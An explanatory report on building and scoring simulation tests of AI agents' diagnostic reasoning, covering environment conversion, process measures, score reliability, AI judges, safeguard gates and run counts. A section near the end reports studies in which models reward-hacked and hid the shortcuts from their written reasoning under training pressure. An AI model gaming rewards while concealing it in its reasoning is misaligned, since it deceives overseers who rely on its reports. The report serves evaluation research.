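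Klu and colleagues turned an existing model of electric cars in Norway into an environment for a reinforcement-learning program. The model covers ten years and includes taxes, car prices and charging stations, among other factors. The program could adjust nine variables and earned rewards for increasing the electric share of all cars. After 100 practice runs, it did better than an untrained program, though not consistently. The program was not a language model, and the experiment showed only that an agent could learn in an environment made from an existing model.

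SDGym's default settings would not suit a test of diagnosis. The agent can see every variable that it cannot change, so a fault meant to be hidden would be visible. The standard reward is the change in a chosen variable from one step to the next. In the factory, this would reward compensation immediately but a repair only from month 4. A simpler version gives 1 point whenever the variable moves in the right direction and subtracts nothing when it moves back. An agent could therefore earn 6 points a year by paying compensation every other month, but only 1 by paying it every month. Designers can replace these rewards with their own function, such as one based on total cost.

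The conversion can also change the model. PySD, one of the two simulators that SDGym relies on, did not support the random function in the Norwegian model's file, so Klu and colleagues replaced it with a fixed number. This was harmless in a demonstration, but it would remove the noise from a test of how agents handle noisy evidence. The other simulator, BPTK-Py, let stocks fall below zero, which an agent might exploit by selling goods that do not exist.

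A designer can now build a month-by-month test with PySD directly. According to PySD's *Advanced Usage*, a guide to the software, a program can run a model one step at a time and change variables before each step. The conversion could go as follows:

1. Choose a model in which one action relieves a symptom quickly and another removes its cause slowly, or add the missing action.
2. Insert the fault. PySD lets a designer replace part of a model with a new function, for example a defect rate that rises in a certain month.
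3. Decide which figures the agent sees for free, which it has to request, and which stay hidden. Add the false clue to the reports and make the discriminating test available.
4. Turn the numbers into text and tools. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* notes that a language model needs written observations and actions instead of lists of numbers, and that the environment must be able to wait for tools that take time to respond.
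5. Run the scripted players on every variant, and adjust the prices or the length of the game if a player that ignores the cause comes out ahead.

PySD can also save a model's state and continue from it later. A tester could use this to compare an agent that has its full history with one that has only its notes, starting both from the same factory at the end of month 4. The saved state leaves out some settings that the designer changed for the first run, so the tester has to enter those again.

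Newer tools let an AI assistant do some of this work. *Stella MCP Server* lets an assistant create, edit and check XMILE models, but has no tool for running them. *Text2Sim MCP Server* can run models in a PySD-compatible format and repeat runs with controlled seeds. A designer could use both to prepare a game, but should not give the agent under test these tools together with the simulation model, because the agent could then read the equations or try out every remedy in advance.

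Researchers have already given AI agents some system-dynamics tasks designed for people. In 2025, *Exploring AI Performance In Dynamic Decision-Making* rebuilt a fishery experiment by Erling Moxnes in which people had bought too many boats and depleted the fish. The AI expanded its fleet more cautiously and kept its finances stable. In a 2026 pilot study, *Do LLM-based AI agents missteer accumulation processes like humans?*, ChatGPT agents managed a two-stage production process for 25 days. They did better than people, but both did poorly compared with a simple rule based on Little's Law (the average number of items in a process equals the rate at which they pass through times the average time each spends there).

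Both tasks test whether an agent understands stocks and delays, but neither requires it to find a hidden fault. The fishery task could be adapted to include one, such as pollution in the spawning grounds that reduces catches just after a rival fleet arrives. Buying more boats would raise the catch for a season or two, while cleaning the water would take years to help. A survey of young fish could show whether the fleet or the pollution caused the decline.

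## How can such a test be scored, and how far can the scores be trusted?

The total cost of a game does not show how an agent reached it. An agent that guesses the right cause can spend less than one that investigates, as in the factory with the worn machine. To detect premature closure, symptom-chasing and persistence against evidence, a tester has to score the agent's decisions during the game.

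### Six measures of process

In the table, an agent "commits" when it submits a diagnosis or orders its first expensive remedy.

| Measure | Formula | Failure it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive evidence seen | decisive findings seen before commitment ÷ decisive findings available | Premature closure, through stopping the search early |
| Choice of tests | share of the agent's tests that are discriminating ÷ share expected from random choice | Premature closure, through testing without comparing explanations |
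| Delay in revising | steps from a clear refutation to a new explanation | Persistence against evidence |
| Needless revision | revisions after meaningless results ÷ meaningless results received | Giving up sound explanations too easily |
| Relapse rate | times the symptom returned after treatment stopped ÷ times treatment stopped | Symptom-chasing |
| Spending on symptoms | spending on symptoms ÷ spending on symptoms and causes | Symptom-chasing |

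Suppose a fault has three plausible alternatives, and a different test can rule out each one. An agent that runs two of these tests before ordering a repair has seen 67% of the decisive evidence. It could reach 100% by running every test at the start and ignoring the results. Agents in LUCA behaved similarly, usually finding useful evidence but still misdiagnosing the organism. The tester should also check whether the agent's results had already ruled out its diagnosis.

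An agent's choice of tests can be scored by dividing the share of its tests that are discriminating by the share expected from random choice. If 8 of 40 possible tests are discriminating, random choice would give 20%. An agent that runs 10 tests, 5 of them discriminating, has a ratio of 2.5 (50% ÷ 20%). For the agents in LUCA, the ratio was only about 1.3. An agent can raise its ratio by repeating one good test, which the designer can prevent by counting repeats once. If the five discriminating tests were the same test run five times, the agent ran only six different tests, one of them discriminating, and its ratio drops to 0.8. But this rule is unfair when results are noisy and a repeat is worthwhile.

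The delay in revising is the time from when the evidence clearly contradicts an agent's explanation to when the agent names another cause. If the contradiction comes in month 6 of a 12-month game and the agent names another cause in month 7, the delay is one month. If it never names one, the tester knows only that the delay is longer than six months. Leaving out runs without a revision would make a stubborn agent look quick. If an agent revises after one month in five runs and never revises in five others, its average delay without those others is one month. The share of runs in which it revises within two months, 50%, is more informative. The designer also has to decide in advance what counts as a clear refutation, because almost any bad month can look like one in hindsight.

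An agent that changes its explanation every month would also have a delay of one month. To detect this, the game should include some uninformative results, such as a trial batch of only five items, which would usually contain no defects even if the worn machine were at fault. Suppose an agent changes its explanation after 8 of 10 real refutations (80%) and 3 of 10 uninformative results (30%). The difference is 50 percentage points, whereas it would be zero for an agent that always or never changes its explanation. The two kinds of result should look alike, because if all the real refutations were laboratory reports and all the uninformative results were complaints from managers, an agent could get a perfect score just by trusting laboratory reports over complaints.

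An agent that stops treating a symptom four times and sees it return three times has a relapse rate of 75%. An agent that never stops treating it has no relapses, even if the cause remains. The program can check for this by ending all treatment after the agent's last decision and running the simulation for another three months. In the factory, monthly complaints would then double from 10 to 20 if the agent had only paid compensation, and stay near zero if it had repaired the machine.

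The agent that only compensated customers spent all its money on symptoms. The agent that tested and then repaired spent 35% on symptoms, with 16 going to compensation and 30 to the repair. A lower share is not always better, because the cheapest policy over the year spent 29% on symptoms. An agent can also lower its share by buying unnecessary repairs. The agent that blamed the supplier scores 59% if the tester counts its useless change of supplier as spending on a cause, and 100% if only spending on the real fault counts.

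### What did a score in Lohhausen measure?

Psychologists have argued for decades about what scores in microworlds mean. In Lohhausen, a simulated town, scores correlated only weakly with intelligence test results. According to Dörner and Funke, the players who did well could stay calm and switch easily between analysing details and taking a broader view. If they are right, the scores measured an ability that intelligence tests miss.

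There is a less interesting explanation. If a score depends largely on chance, it cannot correlate strongly with anything. Psychologists describe how consistent a test is by its reliability, which runs from 0 (pure chance) to 1 (no chance at all). Low reliability weakens a correlation as follows:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one test × reliability of the other)

Suppose the true correlation between intelligence and the ability to run a town is 0.6. If the intelligence test has a reliability of 0.9 and a single game has a reliability of 0.3, researchers will observe a correlation of only 0.31. Herrmann, Beckmann and Kretzschmar (2023), in *The role of learning in complex problem solving using MicroDYN*, note that critics have questioned the reliability of early scores in this field.

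Reliability is hard to measure when each person plays once, and adding a second game doesn't solve the problem because the player has learned from the first. Funke describes a solution from Müller, who built two subsystems with the same structure so that researchers could compare a person's results on both. Reliability is easier to measure in AI agents, because an agent can play the same game a hundred times without learning from earlier games if the harness keeps no memory of them.

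### Ten small systems instead of one large one

Many researchers replaced one large simulation with several small ones, both to get consistent scores and because of practical limits. In 2012, PISA, the international comparison of school students, included interactive problems that had to fit into a school timetable. Students explored simple ticket machines, mobile phones and MP3 players.

MicroDYN is a widely used test of this kind. Herrmann and colleagues analysed the results of 241 people, nearly all university students, who each worked on ten small systems for up to five minutes per system. One system, about growing pumpkins, has three inputs with unfamiliar names and two outputs, taste and size. The player goes through it in three steps:

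1. Change the inputs and watch what happens to the outputs.
2. Draw an arrow for each effect that seems to exist.
3. Receive the correct diagram and use it to bring the outputs to given targets.

Herrmann and colleagues scored only the player's diagram, partly because people can reach the targets without understanding the system, by repeating changes that help and reversing those that don't. The score is the share of real effects the player found minus the share of non-existent effects the player drew. In the pumpkin system, three of the six possible arrows from inputs to outputs are real. A player who draws two real arrows and one false one gets 2/3 − 1/3 = 0.33, and a player who draws all six gets zero.

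Half of the systems also had outputs that changed by themselves. To detect this, a player must leave every input at zero for one step before changing the inputs one at a time. Players drew a perfect diagram in 81% of cases when nothing changed by itself, but only 44% when something did. The Moro team that stopped spraying against flies had a similar difficulty, because it never saw how fast the flies multiplied without insecticide. A small system can therefore reproduce at least one of the errors that Dörner and Güss saw in large ones.

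The data also show why one game is not enough. Only 31% of the variation in scores was between people, and the rest was between different results of the same person. If 0.31 is the reliability of a single system, a standard formula gives the reliability of an average over k systems:

reliability of k systems = k × 0.31 ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × 0.31)

For ten systems the result is 0.82. This is a rough estimate, because the systems differed in difficulty on purpose.

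### What small systems leave out

Dörner and Funke think this approach lost what made the problems complex. In a MicroDYN system, more of an input always has more of the same effect, and people can understand the system in a few minutes. They need only one strategy, varying one thing at a time, and the test becomes routine once they learn it. Dörner and Funke find it hard to imagine a manager solving business problems this way. They quote Funke's warning that minimal complex systems "run the danger of becoming minimal valid systems".

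Dörner and Funke argue that a test of complex problem solving must be able to produce the hasty thinking that people show under pressure, which a five-minute task about pumpkins is unlikely to do. They don't insist on thousands of variables, since small nonlinear systems can also be unstable and hard to predict, but designers of these short tests don't use such systems.

The case for small systems is even stronger for AI agents than for people, because a program can generate hundreds of variants with a known best policy and an agent doesn't get tired. But Dörner and Funke's objection is also stronger, because a developer could train a model on such systems until it varies one thing at a time by habit and gets full marks. That model might still fail after 300 days of running a company, when results arrive late and its own notes mislead it. Three runs of a long simulation can reveal such a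 failure, but they can't rank models reliably.

A tester can use both kinds of simulation and check whether agents that do well in the small games also do well in the long ones. If they don't, the small games measure some other skill, even if their scores are consistent.

### Can an AI judge do the scoring?

A program can easily count tests and payments, but it is harder to recognise whether an agent has changed its explanation or acted without good reason. Testers often ask a language model to judge this. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) examined how well these judges notice one serious mistake. Agents using GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, both from April 2025, dealt with customers of an airline and a shop in the tau2-bench benchmark. Im ran 2,160 conversations and recorded every change the agents made to the database.

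Im uses the term "premature commitment" for cases where an agent changes the database when the rules require it to leave the data alone, for example by cancelling a booking that the customer had no right to cancel. Premature closure is settling on a belief too early rather than acting too early, but an agent that acts without checking the conditions may show both.

Im and a colleague labelled 120 of the conversations without seeing the automatic scores and confirmed 11 premature commitments. They also found 55 conversations in which the agent did everything right. The table shows how often different evaluators misjudged conversations in these two groups when the AI judges could read the full conversations.

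| Evaluator | Premature commitments passed (of 11) | Correct conversations failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, given the rules | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1, given the rules | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the rules | 0 | 40 |
| Simple program | 0 | 2 |
| Benchmark's own scoring | 0 | 9 |

The simple program uses no language model. Its only inputs are whether the task called for a change to the database and whether the agent made one. The benchmark's own scoring compares the final database with the correct one.

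GPT-4.1 mini gave the same verdict twice on 98% of the 2,160 conversations, but agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56%. A judge can be consistent and still miss the mistakes that matter. GPT-5.6 Sol did better, but when Im gave it the company's rules, it became so strict that it failed most of the correct conversations too. Without the rules, Sol might pass anywhere from about a quarter to four fifths of premature commitments; the range is wide because there were only 11 cases.

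The simple program can't determine whether a change was the right one. People found 53 conversations in which the agent had made a wrong decision about changing the data, and the program detected 24 of them. Most of those it missed contained a change that the task did call for, but with the wrong content or at the wrong time. The human labels are imperfect too. The two labelers agreed 65% of the time on whether the agent had followed the rules, and 74% of the time after they clarified their criteria. But they agreed independently on 10 of the 11 premature commitments.

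Designers of a simulation can score more of an agent's behaviour with simple programs than a company can, because they already know which actions are right. If they need an AI judge to classify an agent's explanations, they can first test whether it recognises the failures in records from scripted players that chase symptoms or close prematurely.

### Safeguards that saw too little

Im also tested gates, safeguards that check an agent's action before it takes effect. Without gates, 11% of conversations contained a premature commitment. With the full set of gates, a second model (GPT-4.1 mini) checked each planned change. The agent had up to two chances to correct a rejected change, and the software ended the conversation if the change still failed.

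The gates did not significantly reduce premature commitments for either model, in the airline or in the shop. They may have done harm for GPT-4.1 in the shop. Comparing matched runs, Im found 17 cases where the agent decided correctly only without the gates and 4 where it decided correctly only with them. After a correction for the number of comparisons, this difference could be due to chance.

The checking model received only the first 800 characters of each message, and the recorded steps of two conversations suggest that this is what went wrong. In one, the status of an order came at character 950, so the checking model could not confirm it and rejected a legitimate change five times. The software then ended the conversation. In the other, the shortened record left out the step in which the customer had proved their identity. Im did not measure how much of the overall result came from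 this defect.

GPT-4.1 had tried to make the right change, but the gate had stopped it. A tester who saw only the final scores might have concluded that the agent was too cautious to help these customers.

### Failed connections and repeated games

Technical faults can also look like bad decisions. In *MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026), four agents each ran one company in a supply chain for 12 periods. Amar tested three small models at low reasoning effort: DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM 5.3 Flash and GPT-6 Luna. In the first round, 22 of DeepSeek's 288 replies and 8 of Luna's failed, either because they exceeded the length limit or because the model's provider was limiting requests. The software treated each failure as an order for zero units and recorded it as a broken rule.

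Recording failed replies as decisions made the agents look more erratic and less obedient than they were. In the factory, for example, a failed reply recorded as "no compensation this month" could look like a relapse. The failures were easy to miss because DeepSeek and Luna often chose to order nothing anyway. Amar raised the length limit from 4,000 to 12,000 tokens, but seven of DeepSeek's replies still failed because the model used all its tokens on hidden reasoning. Never answering is a real problem, but it is different from bad judgement, so Amar now reports the two separately.

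Amar then replayed some games with the same customer demand and the same instructions. In one pair of Luna's games without any failed replies, the factory's orders varied 7 times as much as customer demand in the first game and 113 times as much in the second. The random seed had fixed customer demand but not the model's answers, and small early differences grew along the chain, as in the beer game.

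The replays also changed what Amar would have concluded about a fire at the supplier. In the second round, the fire seemed to make the swings in the factory's orders about six times as large, with the average ratio rising from 17 to 99. In the first round, the ratio was 64 without the fire and 60 with it, so it hardly changed, although some of the games without the fire included failed replies.

### When written reasoning leaves something out

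To measure how quickly an agent revises an explanation, a tester has to know what the agent believes. The agent's written reasoning is the most obvious evidence, but a model's reasoning can omit what the model is doing. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The example concerns reward hacking, or getting credit for a task through a shortcut that does not accomplish it.

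In a small training run that was not part of any production model, the training process put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words about hacking in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4% over the run. In a comparable run where the training process could no longer see the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning, which suggests that the pressure caused the drop in mentions.

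A tester who counted mentions of shortcuts would have thought the model was improving. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026) reports a related problem in open models. When training penalized the models for moving too far from the original model, they learned to take shortcuts while writing as if they were solving the problem.

Neither experiment was about diagnosis, but both affect how much we should trust counts based on what agents write. Ríos-García and colleagues counted revised hypotheses this way, and Riddell and colleagues counted early fixation. An agent may also have changed its mind without writing so, or written that it was reconsidering and then carried on as before.

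The agent's actions are better evidence than what it writes. If an agent writes that the machine is at fault but keeps paying to change suppliers, the tester should not count this as a revised diagnosis. The tester can also ask for a prediction before each test, such as how many defects the agent expects if the machine is at fault and how many if the supplier is. A program can compare these numbers with the correct ones, so fluent writing does not raise the score. Developers should also avoid rewarding agents during training for reasoning that looks careful, since agents might learn to make their reasoning look careful when it isn't.

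### How many runs does a comparison need?

Repeating one game many times provides less information than the number of runs suggests, because runs of the same game resemble one another. Im's 2,160 conversations came from 90 tasks with 24 runs each, so the statistical analysis treated each task's runs as a group. The loss of information can be estimated as follows:

effective number of runs = number of runs ÷ (1 + (runs per task − 1) × correlation between runs of the same task)

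If that correlation were a hypothetical 0.3, 2,160 runs would give about as much information as 273 independent ones. Testers who can do more runs should therefore usually add new variants before repeating existing ones.

For a comparison of two agents' average scores, a common rule of thumb is:

runs per agent ≈ 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference to detect)²

With this many independent runs, the tester has about an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, and a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no difference.

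In Amar's results, Luna played six games with the fire, and the ratios for its factory were 7, 52, 83, 89, 113 and 133. Their average is 79 and their standard deviation is about 45. Under the rule, a tester who wanted to detect whether another model's average ratio was 20 lower would need 16 × (45 ÷ 20)², or 81, games for each model. Detecting a difference of 40 would take about 20 games each. With three games each, the tester could reliably detect only a difference of about 104, which is larger than Luna's average.

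The standard deviation is uncertain because it comes from only six games, played with three sets of customers, so detecting a difference of 20 could take anywhere from about 30 to almost 500 games. The tester could start with 20 games per model and then recalculate the number needed. This is cheap with small models. Amar's pilot included 18 games between AI agents and cost less than $1, so 162 games should cost less than $10.
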